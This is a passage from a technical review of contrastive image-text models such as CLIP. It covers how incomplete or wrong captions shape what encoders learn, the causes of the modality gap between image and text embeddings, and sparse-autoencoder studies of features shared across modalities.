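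The result changes if the embedding has a second coordinate. Encoders that use only the shape now have an infinite loss, because their embeddings lie on a line within a square, while encoders that add the colour have a loss of 1/12. With a coordinate to spare, the idealised loss favours including an unreliable property, and Daunhawer and colleagues saw this with colour in their rendered scenes. The loss therefore excludes misstated properties only if the embedding is exactly the right size. Nobody knows the right size for photographs and their captions, and CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of coordinates.

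### A faithful translation as the complete case

A corollary of the theorem is that the best encoders recover all of an image's semantic properties if its captions omit and misstate none of them. Cai and colleagues treat only images and text, but the same mathematics should apply to a sentence and its translation. The sentence takes the place of the image, its semantic properties are the things it says, and the wording in each language is the modality-specific part. If the translation is faithful, the best encoders should keep everything the sentence says and discard how either language puts it, which would give a representation of meaning that does not depend on the language.

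Some of the assumptions are harder to accept for language than for images. Meanings and words are discrete, and a writer's wording usually depends on the content. Some languages also force the translator to specify a detail, as Persian does with whether an uncle is maternal or paternal. That detail is then present on one side of the pair and missing or guessed on the other, so the best encoders should drop it. The corollary also applies only to training that matches sentences with their translations, while most language models learn by predicting text.

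Completeness in this sense depends on the source. The same German sentence can be complete when paired with the English caption it translates but incomplete when paired with the photograph.

### Experiments with controlled captions

Cai and colleagues tested their predictions on data whose text content they controlled, training the encoders with practical contrastive losses instead of the idealised one. The first dataset was numerical, with ten semantic variables shared by both sides and five more unique to each side. When the semantic variables were independent, the embeddings predicted the reliably stated ones almost perfectly and the omitted ones hardly at all. In one test, the text included eight of the ten variables, two of which could be wrong. A nonlinear predictor using the image embeddings scored 0.96 or more on the six reliable variables and 0.01 or less on the two error-prone and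 two omitted ones.

When the variables were correlated, the six reliable ones scored 0.99, but the four omitted or unreliable ones now scored between 0.57 and 0.68. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what the encoders use, not what an observer can infer from their representations. Even if training never rewarded an image encoder for representing scaffolding, its representation of bricklayers and walls may still support a good guess about it. Omitting a property from captions therefore does not prevent a model from making decisions that depend on it, a point Cai and colleagues raise about socially sensitive attributes.

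They also tested an embedding that was too large, with five coordinates for three stated variables. In the independent case, no omitted variable scored above 0.04, so training with the practical loss did not encode the omitted variables in the spare coordinates.

The second test used photographs from the MPI3D-Complex dataset, which contains 460,800 small images of real objects in every combination of seven factors. The generated text could mention five of these: the object's colour, shape and size, the height of the camera and the colour of the background. Cai and colleagues began with descriptions of colour alone and added one factor at a time. Image embeddings generally predicted a factor well once the text included it and poorly before that. When descriptions gave only the colour, embeddings with two to four coordinates predicted it almost perfectly but the other factors poorly.

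To simulate errors, they replaced a factor's value in 90% of descriptions with a random one, which was sometimes the same as the original. An object could have one of four shapes, so about two thirds of the descriptions gave the wrong shape. Embeddings predicted such factors poorly, as the theory implies, but this error rate is extreme, and the experiment does not show what happens when captions get a property wrong one time in twenty. The theorem does not distinguish between the two cases, but in the calculation above, the penalty for using an unreliable property is proportional to how often captions misstate it.

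In the third dataset, Causal3DIdent, the properties depend on each other. The object's position narrows its hue to a third of the possible range, and the spotlight's position influences the colour of the light and the background. When the text named only the shape, the image embeddings predicted only the shape. When the text also included the horizontal position, they also partly predicted the object's colour, which the text had not mentioned.

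Leaving information out of the text sometimes helped. Cai and colleagues distorted two of the ten variables in the numerical data after training, to imitate a change in conditions. Classifiers then performed better if the training text had omitted or scrambled suitable variables, because the embeddings did not rely on them. When conditions stayed the same, fuller text gave better predictions.

### The idealised loss and local recovery

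The theorem applies to an idealised loss that CLIP and similar models do not minimise. In very large batches, the denominator of the real loss becomes an average over other items that gives nearby ones more weight, and this average differs from the entropy. Cai and colleagues state that the two losses need not have the same best solutions, so they rely on their experiments rather than the proof for real training.

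The other limit is that the theorem guarantees recovery only locally. Small changes in a reliably stated property almost always change the embedding, but two quite different images may still have the same one. Cai and colleagues show this with two properties, each between 0 and 1, that captions always state correctly. Their encoder treats the first as a distance from the centre of a disc and the second as an angle that goes around the disc twice as the property runs from 0 to 1. It then reshapes the disc into a square, keeping the points evenly spread. If the second property is colour, two images that differ only in having colour values of 0.2 and 0.7 get the same embedding. Both encoders can do this in the same way, so each pair still matches perfectly and the loss is still zero.

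An earlier version of the paper claimed full recovery, as other work in this line does. The last step of Daunhawer and colleagues' proof relies on the same kind of argument, so their guarantee probably needs the same correction. The correction would not affect the conclusion that the best encoders ignore omitted properties. In the experiments, the reliably stated variables were easy to recover.

### Captions that omit different things each time

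For photographs, the most important assumption is that every caption omits the same properties. This is false even for the two English captions of the bricklayers, which omit different properties. Cai and colleagues list random omission as a problem for future work.

In *SmartCLIP*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) expect incomplete captions to seriously harm what CLIP learns. They discuss a picture of a teddy bear with several captions, one of which mentions a pen and another a chair. They argue that if the image's vector has to match both captions, it can keep only the bear, and CLIP may lose the pen and the chair. This reasoning is sound under the idealised loss. The image encoder gets no information about which caption its output will have to match, so perfect agreement is possible only for properties that every caption mentions.

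The real loss does not require perfect agreement, only that the true caption fit better than the others. Take again the scene with ten yes-or-no attributes, of which each caption reports three at random. No attribute appears in every caption, so no property qualifies as reliably stated. Yet a simple pair of encoders handles the task well while keeping all ten. The image vector has ten coordinates, each $+1/\sqrt{10}$ or $-1/\sqrt{10}$ depending on whether the attribute is present. The caption vector has $+1/\sqrt{3}$ or $-1/\sqrt{3}$ for each attribute it reports and 0 elsewhere. The cosine between an image and a caption that is true of it is

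$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.55,$$

and a single false statement lowers it to $1/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.18. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the true caption gets about 180 times the weight of the false one.

An image encoder that dropped one attribute would do worse, because it could not reject captions that misreport it. The caption carries three bits about the scene, and three captions in ten mention any given attribute, so dropping one loses 0.3 bits on average. The loss would range from zero if captions never mentioned the attribute to one bit if they always did. By this calculation, random omission weakens the reward for representing a property in proportion to how often captions omit it, but only consistent omission removes the reward. The cosine of 0.55 also shows that an image embedding that keeps more than the caption states cannot match the caption's embedding exactly,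 which is relevant to the modality gap.

Xie and colleagues change the loss so that the image does not have to match what the caption leaves out. In their model, each caption has a mask that marks the properties it mentions, and a small network estimates this mask from the caption. Training compares the text with only the marked part of the image's vector, while keeping the mask as small as possible. They prove that this recovers every group of properties that captions mention, and the unions and overlaps of those groups. If one caption mentions a bear and a pen and another mentions a bear and a chair, the method can isolate the bear even if no caption mentions it alone.

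The proof requires every combination of property values to be possible with every mask. Real captioners may well violate this. If people state a banana's colour only when it is not yellow, a yellow banana never occurs with a mask that includes colour. Xie and colleagues mention a related problem, that some images have fewer captions than others.

SmartCLIP improves retrieval. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on about a million images with long captions and compared the result with Long-CLIP, an earlier model for long text. On photographs from the Flickr30K collection, the smaller version of SmartCLIP ranked a correct caption first 55.6% of the time, compared with 46.8% for Long-CLIP. But on ImageNet image classification, the larger version scored 72.5%, below the original CLIP's 75.3%. The retrieval gains show that masking is useful, but they are not direct evidence that ordinary CLIP had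 lost information about the pen or the chair.

Captions can also be incomplete because they are vague, as when someone describes a photograph of a labrador as a dog or an animal. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, analyse this case with fixed image vectors and trainable text vectors. Training moves the vector for "dog" towards the average vector of the images captioned as dogs, including labradors and corgis. General terms therefore end up near the specific terms they cover, and the text vectors take on an arrangement already present in the image vectors. Concepts that no caption names all receive the same text vector, since nothing in the data distinguishes them.

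Nguyen and colleagues also found some of this arrangement in an image encoder before any training. They measured the share of unrelated concepts that lie as close to a concept as its own subtypes do. This share was about 28% for the untrained image encoder, 76% for random vectors and 3% for CLIP after training. An image encoder therefore has some information before it is trained on any captions. The theorems describe only the best solution, and real training may stop before it removes everything the captions omit.

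### Concept coverage in LAION-400M

Cai and colleagues also studied LAION-400M, a real training set of about 400 million images with text from the web. For 146 concepts in 15 groups, they counted the captions that mention each concept or a synonym. On average, a colour appears in 2.16% of captions and an everyday object in 1.63%. A term for image processing, such as "sepia", appears in 0.0118%, and a stereotype about people in 0.0003%.

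They then tested two models trained on this collection. For each concept they gathered up to 200 photographs from Flickr, and the models had to pick the right label from all the labels in the concept's group. Both did better on animals and objects, which captions mention often, than on emotions and judgements of character, which captions rarely mention.

Cai and colleagues warn that this comparison is descriptive. The groups also differ in how often the concepts occur in pictures, how hard they are to see and how well the labels work as prompts. A photograph may clearly show that an animal is a zebra, but it can hardly show that a person is "immoral". The test sets also differed in size, with 65 to 124 photographs for each animal and only 15 to 29 for each judgement of character.

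A low coverage rate may mean that captioners leave a concept out or that few pictures show it, so the rates alone don't measure omission. To separate the two, we need to know which pictures show the concept, as Berger and Ponti did.

The rates do help to explain what a larger dataset can and cannot change. The idealised loss is an average over all the pairs that a given way of collecting captions could produce. A larger dataset estimates that average more accurately, but the theorem already assumes the exact average, so more pairs of the same kind do not change the best solution. If no caption states the size of a cat, training on a billion more captioned images of cats will not reward an encoder for representing size. Only different captions or a different training objective would do that.

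A larger dataset can help a model learn about properties that captions rarely mention, though it adds no information about properties they never mention. If a given image-processing term appears in 0.0118% of captions, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one mention, which is too few to learn from. The full 400 million would contain about 47,000.

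## How incomplete captions push image and text representations apart

In trained models, image vectors are systematically separated from caption vectors. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2022) discovered this separation, called the modality gap, in CLIP and in models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences. Because of the gap, a photograph of bricklayers tends to lie closer to other photographs than to its own caption.

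### Two measures of the gap

Liang and colleagues measured the gap as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. For $N$ matching pairs with image vectors $x_i$ and text vectors $y_i$, all of length one, it is

$$\mathrm{L2M} = \Big\lVert \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x_i - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i \Big\rVert.$$

The value lies between 0 and 2, and for CLIP it was 0.82 on photographs and captions from MSCOCO.

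Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, point out that this distance ignores which caption belongs to which image. The two sets of vectors could cover the same region while every caption lay far from its own image. It also ignores how much of the sphere a model uses, although a given distance means more if all the vectors are crowded together. Their alternative, the relative modality gap, uses the distance $d(x,y) = (1-\cos(x,y))/2$:

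$$\mathrm{RMG} = \frac{\bar d_{\text{match}}}{\tfrac12\big(\bar d_{\text{image}} + \bar d_{\text{text}}\big) + \bar d_{\text{match}}}.$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{match}}$ is the average distance between an image and its own text, and $\bar d_{\text{image}}$ and $\bar d_{\text{text}}$ are the average distances between different images and between different texts. The score is 0 if every image coincides with its own text. It is 0.5 if images are as far from their own texts, on average, as two items of the same modality are from each other.

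The relative gap and the distance between means can give different results. In the scene with ten attributes, an image and a true caption had a cosine of 0.55, which is a distance of 0.23. Two random scenes, or two random captions, are 0.5 apart on average, so the relative gap is 0.31. But both sets of vectors are centred on the origin, so the distance between their means is zero. Omission alone therefore does not put images and texts in separate regions.

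### A ceiling on alignment and a floor under the loss

Schrodi and colleagues trace the separation to information imbalance, the fact that an image contains much that its caption leaves out. As in the teddy bear example, one image vector has to suit every caption the image might have. Let $u$ be the image's vector and $v$ the vector of a caption drawn at random from the possible ones. Their average cosine is

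$$\mathbb{E}[u\cdot v] = u\cdot\mathbb{E}[v] \le \lVert\mathbb{E}[v]\rVert.$$

The best $u$ points towards the average of the possible caption vectors. An average of unit vectors that point in different directions has length less than 1, so the maximum alignment is below 1 and falls as the possible captions become more varied.

Incomplete captions also set a minimum for the loss. Suppose a batch contains four photographs of bricklayers, all with the caption "Brick layers constructing a wall". The caption fits all four equally well, so the model does best by giving each photograph a probability of 1/4. Favouring one would reduce the loss on that pair but increase the total loss on the other three by more. However good the encoders are, the average loss on these pairs cannot fall below $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If every photograph had a caption that fitted no other, the minimum would be zero.

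Ambiguity on this scale is mild. A caption that reports three of the ten attributes fits one scene in eight, or about 4,096 of the 32,768 scenes in a batch the size of CLIP's, so the loss cannot fall below about 8.3. Random guessing would give a loss of 10.4. The difference, 2.1, is the three bits the caption conveys, expressed in natural logarithms.

Schrodi and colleagues argue that once alignment can't improve further, training can lower the loss only by making non-matching images and texts less similar. The denominator of CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, so this pushes the two modalities apart. They conjecture that training uses only a few of the embedding's coordinates to do this, since two are enough to separate CLIP's image vectors perfectly from its text vectors.

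The argument needs a qualification, because moving all images away from all texts also makes matching pairs less similar. Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, analyse a simple version of such a move. They give every image vector an extra coordinate $\gamma$ and every text vector an extra coordinate $-\gamma$, and shrink the other coordinates to keep the length at one. The cosine $u\cdot v$ then becomes

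$$(1-\gamma^2)\,u\cdot v - \gamma^2.$$

The subtracted $\gamma^2$ is the same for every pair, so it cancels in the loss. The remaining factor, $1-\gamma^2$, has the same effect as raising the temperature from $\tau$ to $\tau/(1-\gamma^2)$. In this model, a gap of 0.82 corresponds to $\gamma = 0.41$, which would in effect raise CLIP's final temperature from 0.01 to 0.012. A gap of this kind makes the model's probabilities less extreme but does not help to tell matching pairs from others.

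Less extreme probabilities reduce the loss when captions are ambiguous. Suppose one of the four bricklayer photographs has a cosine with the caption that is 0.1 higher than the others'. At a temperature of 0.01, that photograph gets nearly all the probability, and the average loss over the four pairs is about 7.5, compared with 1.39 if the cosines were equal. A gap between image and text representations that halved the differences between cosines would reduce the loss to about 3.8.

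This agrees with a second part of Schrodi and colleagues' account, that the gap lets a model express uncertainty. To test this, they took a CLIP model trained on full captions and trained it further on fragments a quarter as long. They let the temperature change in one run and froze it in the other. The model's probabilities became similarly uncertain in both runs, but the gap grew much more with the temperature frozen.

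If the temperature can also make a model less certain, it is less clear why an ordinary model needs a gap between image and text embeddings. CLIP's temperature ended at the lowest value its developers allowed, which suggests that training favoured sharper probabilities overall. Schrodi and colleagues point out that the temperature applies to all pairs alike, whereas changes to the embeddings can make the model less certain about some images than others.

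Uncertainty also allows a gap but does not require one. Schrodi and colleagues searched for the best positions of two images and two texts on a circle, where each image appeared twice with its own text and once with the other text. In the best arrangement they found, the images were 42° apart and the texts 150° apart, with the centres of the two groups on opposite sides of the circle. They correctly present this as evidence that a gap can exist at the lowest possible loss. But the loss here depends only on how much higher an image's cosine is with its own text than with the other text, and in their arrangement the difference is 0.69. Placing each image exactly on top of its own text, with the two pairs about 72° apart, gives the same difference and therefore the same loss, so the loss alone cannot determine which arrangement results.

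### Experiments with fuller and sparser captions

Experiments on artificial images give the cleanest evidence that captions matter. Schrodi and colleagues varied the thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour of handwritten digits. Each caption named the digit and one to five of these attributes, as in "5-large-yellow", and the choice of attributes varied from caption to caption. The images stayed the same throughout. They trained small CLIP models in batches of 128. If all combinations are equally common, a caption that gives only the digit and its size fits about six other images in the batch, while a caption with all five attributes usually fits none.

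As the captions became fuller, the gap shrank and the models recognised digits and attributes better. When the captions included all five attributes, training closed the gap even though it had been large at the start.

Even these captions left out the handwriting, so the images still contained more information than the texts. This fits Cai and colleagues' theorem, because an encoder can ignore a property that every caption omits and still match the captions exactly. The ceiling comes from uncertainty about what a caption will include, $H(C\mid X)$, so "information imbalance" is a slightly misleading name for it. By this reasoning, a captioner who always filled in the same form would cause no gap, however much the form left out, and neither would a faithful translation.

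To test real captions, Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models for 30 epochs on about 9.3 million pairs from CC12M, a collection of images with text from the web. The first model had the full captions. For the second, they dropped the first or second half of each caption at random, and for the third they kept only a randomly chosen consecutive quarter of the words. The gap was smaller with fuller captions. The models with full and half captions ended with very similar losses on new data, but the one with full captions was clearly better at retrieval. Cutting a caption also makes it shorter and often ungrammatical, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with digits.

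Models trained on filtered web data show the same pattern. For the largest version of the CommonPool collection, with up to 12.8 billion pairs, the relative gap was 0.586 without filtering and between 0.531 and 0.543 with it. Filtering removes both pairs whose image and caption are unrelated and pairs with sparse captions, so the result does not show the effect of omission alone. The smallest version, with at most 12.8 million pairs, had a relative gap of 0.533 without filtering, so adding more unfiltered pairs did not close the gap.

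Whether the gap does harm is harder to establish. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 ready-made models and found that those with larger gaps did slightly better, if anything, at retrieval and classification. They attribute this to other differences, such as model size, which had rank correlations of about 0.6 with performance among models trained on large datasets. When they compared models trained on the same data, a smaller relative gap went with better performance in seven of ten cases. But the groups contained just 7 to 20 models, and one of the three statistically significant results linked a smaller relative gap to worse performance.

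Simple ways of closing the gap after training, such as shifting one set of vectors onto the other, did not improve performance either. Images and texts also differ in which concepts lie near each other, and a shift does not correct this. For each class of object, Schrodi and colleagues ranked the other classes by similarity, once with image vectors and once with text vectors. In most tests, about half of all pairs of classes were in a different order in the two rankings, as expected if the rankings were unrelated.

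### Object bias

An image doesn't determine which details its caption will mention, so an image encoder aligns best with captions on average by giving the most weight to the content they are most likely to mention. Suppose each caption of the artificial images mentions the digit and one of the five attributes, chosen at random, and the caption's vector gives equal weight to both. The average caption vector then gives the digit five times as much weight as each attribute, and the best image vector has the same proportions. The average cosine similarity between that image vector and a caption vector is 0.77. Leaving the attributes out of both encoders would allow a cosine of 1, but the model could no longer distinguish a blue 5 from a red one.

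Schrodi and colleagues call the resulting preference object bias and measure it by what makes two images similar to the model. Let $\Delta_{\text{object}}$ be how much more similar images are, on average, when they show the same object than when they show different ones, and let $\Delta_{\text{attribute}}$ be the same for attributes. Their score is

$$\mathrm{MOAD} = \tfrac12\big(\Delta_{\text{object}} - \Delta_{\text{attribute}}\big),$$

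which is positive when objects count for more. Most of the 98 models had a positive score, and those trained on the largest datasets had lower ones.

The bias toward objects depends on how likely a caption is to mention something when the image shows it, rather than on how common the word is overall. In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images with text, attribute words are more frequent than object words. Suppose that "red" appears in 2% of captions and something red in 40% of pictures, while "zebra" is a very rare word that appears in nearly every caption of a zebra. When an encoder detects red in an image, the caption has only a one in twenty chance of including the word, whereas a caption for an image with a zebra is almost certain to include "zebra".

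Schrodi and colleagues used the artificial digits to separate the two explanations. In the first condition, every word was equally frequent, but every caption named the digit and only a fifth named the size. The image encoder with the smallest embedding had a bias of 0.41 towards digits. In the second condition, every caption mentioned everything, so "large" was five times as frequent as "seven", and the bias fell to 0.14. If word frequency caused the bias, there would have been none in the first condition and a bias towards attributes in the second. The remaining 0.14 needs a different explanation, perhaps that a digit rules out more of the other images than a size does.

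In a further test, they trained five models on captions that always mentioned one factor, different for each model, plus another chosen at random. Each model was biased towards the factor its captions always mentioned. The bias was stronger in image encoders, which have to guess what the caption mentions, than in text encoders. But reducing object bias may not help with attributes. Among the 98 models, those better at recognising objects were usually better at attributes too, whatever their bias.

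### Separation before training

Liang and colleagues had attributed the gap to how encoders are initialized and trained, rather than to what captions omit. They found that a neural network's outputs lie in a narrow cone even before training. An untrained image network's outputs for two arbitrary inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and random noise also produced a cone. Different random starting weights produce different cones, so a model with two encoders starts with a gap between their outputs. On this account, training then preserves the gap.

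Liang and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by training CLIP on MSCOCO from an ordinary start and from one where they had rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed the difference in content by replacing the text encoder with a second image encoder and training on pairs of identical photographs. Schrodi and colleagues repeated this with identical starting weights, then, in half of the training pairs, cropped the second photograph so that it contained less. The table gives the distance between the means in Liang and colleagues' runs with captions and Schrodi and colleagues' runs with pairs of photographs.

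| Training pairs | Gap at the start | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and captions, ordinary start | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Photographs and captions, gap removed at the start | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Identical photographs | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Photographs, half of the second copies cropped | 0.00 | 0.27 |

Image and text representations can end training far apart even if they start close together. In one model, the gap grew from almost nothing to 0.75. A large initial gap can also close, as it did in the digit models trained with full captions. The initial gap does affect the size of the final one, since the model with an ordinary start ended with a much larger gap than the model that started with almost none.

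With identical photographs, the two encoders' outputs were still 0.06 apart, and a simple classifier could distinguish them every time. Fahim and colleagues see this as proof that the loss itself creates separation. But the gap was small compared with the 0.27 that partial cropping produced. And when Schrodi and colleagues removed the encoders and moved 1,000 pairs of random vectors directly to reduce the loss, the relative gap fell from 0.499 to 0.006.

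The gap also seems to depend on a low temperature. Liang and colleagues found that moving CLIP's image and text vectors closer together raised the loss at a temperature of 0.01 but lowered it at higher temperatures. In a simulation with six pairs, this repulsion disappeared once they removed two mismatched pairs. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained two encoders with identical starting weights on differently rotated, cropped and noisy versions of the same digit. The distance between the two encoders' mean vectors was 0.75 at a temperature of 0.01 and about 0.07 at 0.09 and above. They argue that a wrong ranking raises the loss sharply at low temperatures, so a model that cannot avoid mistakes limits the loss by making all its cosines more alike. Incomplete captions are one reason why mistakes are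 unavoidable.

Mager and colleagues also show that incomplete captions do not force images and texts into separate regions under every loss. They continued CLIP's training on MSCOCO with a loss that occasionally compares images with images and texts with texts. When these made up about 1% of the comparisons with wrong candidates, the gap was 0.12, compared with 0.88 under the ordinary loss, and retrieval was equally good. Matching pairs still lay 0.83 apart on average, down from 1.38.

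A gap can also persist because training closes it slowly. Yaras and colleagues prove this for the case where every image is already closest to its own caption by a fixed margin. A falling temperature then sharpens the probabilities so quickly that training does little to close the gap. After training time $t$, the gap is at least on the order of $1/(\log t)^2$, so going from 10,000 steps to 100 million lowers this bound only by a factor of four. They also show that the many mismatches between images and captions at random initialization widen the gap early in training.

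Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, reject the cones as an explanation for the gap. They prove that the contrastive loss is lowest when there is no gap, even if each modality stays in a cone. A gap remains if images and texts have collapsed into different lower-dimensional subspaces, as Yi and colleagues observed in CLIP. Their theory assumes this collapse and does not model incomplete captions, which might contribute to it. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) offers some support for a link. It finds that the difference in means explains most of the gap, but that the rest depends on information specific to one modality.

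Together, the experiments support the view that incomplete captions are a major cause of the gap, but its size also depends on the temperature, the starting weights and the comparisons in the loss.

### Languages and other pairs of texts

If unpredictable captions widen the gap, encoders trained on translations should have a much smaller one between languages. No study appears to have applied either gap measure to two languages in an encoder trained contrastively on translations. Such a study would also have to account for architecture. LaBSE, which *Very Low Resource Sentence Alignment* (2022) describes, learned from translation pairs in 109 languages, but its two encoders share all their parameters. They cannot start in separate cones, so finding no gap in LaBSE would not show that the complete content of translations was the reason.

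The nearest evidence comes from matching questions to answers. In *LAReQA*, Roy, Constant and colleagues (2020) trained a shared encoder on this task in 11 languages and tested whether it ranked all 11 versions of a correct answer above the wrong answers. When each training question was paired with an answer in its own language but batches mixed languages, the model scored 0.23 out of 1 and strongly preferred answers in the question's language. It scored 0.52 when each batch was in one language, and 0.66 when a question and its answer could be in different languages.

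This language gap has a different cause from CLIP's modality gap. In a mixed batch, language alone rules out about ten wrong answers in eleven, so training rewards the model for encoding it. CLIP's training doesn't reward encoding modality in this way, because every candidate for an image is a text. *MLAIRE* (2026) similarly suggests that some multilingual search models favour passages in the query's language because they learned from same-language pairs. These models include the multilingual-e5 family, and *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) shows that one model in that family groups texts strongly by language. *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias* (2021) found that removing the main language components from encoders trained on same-language pairs merges the groups.

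Other studies measure how easily an embedding's language can be detected, which is different from measuring a gap. *English Contrastive Learning Can Learn Universal Cross-lingual Sentence Embeddings* (2022) reports that a classifier identified the language of an embedding 91% to 95% of the time after contrastive training on English alone, down from over 99%. Such a classifier can succeed even when the distance is tiny, as it did with the identical photographs. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) found that, in embeddings from language models without contrastive training, a sentence was closer to an unrelated sentence in the same language than to its translation in 36.2% of comparisons.

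A spoken sentence and its transcript differ in modality but hardly in content. *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024) found that the gap between speech and text is often larger than the gap between languages. The exception was SONAR, a model trained explicitly to bridge both gaps, which for most languages placed a spoken sentence closer to its own text than to a translation. A difference in modality therefore need not produce a large gap when the pair has nearly the same content, although SONAR's training also differed from CLIP's in other ways.

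Pairs of texts with unequal content can show whether incompleteness separates representations within one modality. In *Exploring Dual Encoder Architectures for Question Answering*, Dong, Ni and colleagues (2022) trained encoders to match English questions with answers, which usually contain more than the question asks for. In a two-dimensional plot, the questions and answers formed two disjoint groups when the encoders had separate final layers, but the groups were no longer distinguishable when the encoders shared a final layer and were trained on the same pairs. Sharing the layer also raised precision on one standard test from 60.4% to 69.4%. Unequal content is therefore not enough to produce visible separation when the encoders share a layer. *SamToNe* (2023) reports that a shared layer does not always prevent this separation, and proposes extra comparisons within each encoder's outputs,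 much like Mager and colleagues' remedy for CLIP.

No study seems to have measured the gap for summaries or truncated translations. One could train separate encoders on full translations, then repeat the training with a random half of each translation removed, as Schrodi and colleagues did with captions. If unpredictable omission causes the gap, the truncated translations should widen it even though both sides are text.

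## Whether images and captions activate the same features

A model can embed photographs and captions in separate regions, a separation called the modality gap, and still represent scaffolding the same way in both. Adding one constant vector to every image embedding would separate the two groups without changing any feature. The modality gap alone therefore does not show whether a photograph of scaffolding and a sentence about it activate one shared feature, two partly aligned features or two unrelated ones. Three groups of researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study this question in the embeddings of CLIP and similar models, and they disagree.

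### Single-modality features and their partners

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders for four models on 600,000 embeddings of photographs and captions from MSCOCO. Three of the models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, learn by matching images with text, and the fourth, AIMv2, learns by prediction. In all four, most features had a modality score close to 0 or 1, meaning that nearly all of each feature's activity came from either text alone or images alone. A smaller group had scores around 0.5, but it almost disappeared when the researchers weighted each feature by its average activity.

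The pattern does not come from the unstable, rarely used features. In SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99% of all activity, and their directions had an average similarity of 0.92 between training runs, compared with 0.16 for all features. Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the training mixture from five images per text to five texts per image. Mixtures with more images produced more image features, but the most active features of both kinds stayed much the same.

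Single-modality features can still connect images with text. The bridge score between two features is high when they are active on matching pairs and point in similar directions. By this measure, a text feature for bananas was linked to image features for bananas on tables and bananas in people's hands, and an image feature for surfboards was linked to a group of text features for related descriptions. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that such links support the alignment between images and captions even when few features are active for both.

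Each feature's direction was also used to guess whether an embedding came from an image or a text. If a direction mainly encoded modality, nearly every guess would be correct. This was the case for many of the most active features, but guesses based on a substantial number of others were right only about half the time. The directions of these other features contain almost no information about modality, even though each feature is activated by only one modality.

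Papadimitriou and colleagues trace this separation to the step in which the autoencoder sets most activations to zero, so by their account the autoencoder itself creates some of it. Suppose the autoencoder keeps only activations of at least 0.28. If photographs of the sky typically reach 0.30 along the sky direction and sentences about the sky reach 0.25, only the photographs activate the feature, even though both kinds of embedding extend far in that direction.

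### A preference for features that both modalities use

Many different dictionaries can rebuild the same embeddings almost equally well, and an ordinary autoencoder has no reason to prefer one in which images and texts use the same features. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, by Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, adds such a reason. It starts from an assumption about energy, the average squared activation of a feature. If images and texts share concept $k$, its energy should be the same in both:

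$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}\big[z_k^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\big[z_k^2\big].$$

To put this into practice, Dhimoïla and colleagues add a term to the autoencoder's ordinary loss. For a batch of $b$ caption pairs, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \beta\,\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\big(z_i^{\text{image}}, z_i^{\text{text}}\big).$$

The added term rewards the autoencoder for giving an image and its caption similar codes. This is a stricter requirement than equal energy, because a feature could have equal energy in images and texts while responding to different things in each.

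The weight $\beta$ has to be small. Below about 0.0001 the term had almost no effect on CLIP's features, and above 0.001 the autoencoder satisfied it by learning features that were active for every input, which make all codes more alike but carry no information.

Dhimoïla and colleagues first tried the method on artificial embeddings with a known dictionary. Each shared concept had the same direction in both modalities in one version, and different image and text directions in the other. They measured how far the learned directions were from the true ones (lower is better) and how well the learned activations matched the true ones (1 is perfect).

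| Directions in the artificial data | Autoencoder | Distance from true directions | Match with true activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both modalities | Ordinary | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Same in both modalities | With added term | 0.184 | 0.52 |
| Different | Ordinary | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Different | With added term | 0.185 | 0.81 |

When the concepts had shared directions, the ordinary autoencoder learned spurious single-modality features instead of shared ones, and the added term did no harm when the concepts had no shared directions. This is good evidence that an ordinary autoencoder can miss shared features. However, both members of every artificial pair contained the same shared concepts, so the test doesn't cover captions that leave things out.

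#### Results on six models

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained both kinds of autoencoder on a million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M, using embeddings from six models. They counted a feature as shared if its modality score, calculated from energy, was between 0.05 and 0.95. To find out which features account for the alignment, they divided the total bridge score of all feature pairs with at least one shared member by the total for pairs of single-modality features. A ratio above 1 means that shared features account for more of the alignment.

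They also removed the single-modality features, rebuilt the embeddings from the shared features alone, and tested how often an image and its caption ranked each other first in a batch of 256 pairs. The retrieval figures below are for autoencoders with the added term, before and after the removal. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and "large" marks the bigger version of a model.

| Model | Alignment ratio, ordinary | Alignment ratio, with added term | Retrieval on LAION | Retrieval on MSCOCO |
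|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.33 | 4.23 | 88.2% → 76.0% | 53.4% → 43.0% |
| CLIP, large | 1.57 | 4.09 | 90.9% → 89.1% | 56.6% → 53.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 | 95.2% → 93.3% | 61.7% → 57.5% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 8.74 | 16.58 | 96.4% → 96.4% | 67.8% → 63.3% |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 90.7% → 90.1% | 63.6% → 58.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 30.7% → 31.3% | 63.6% → 60.0% |

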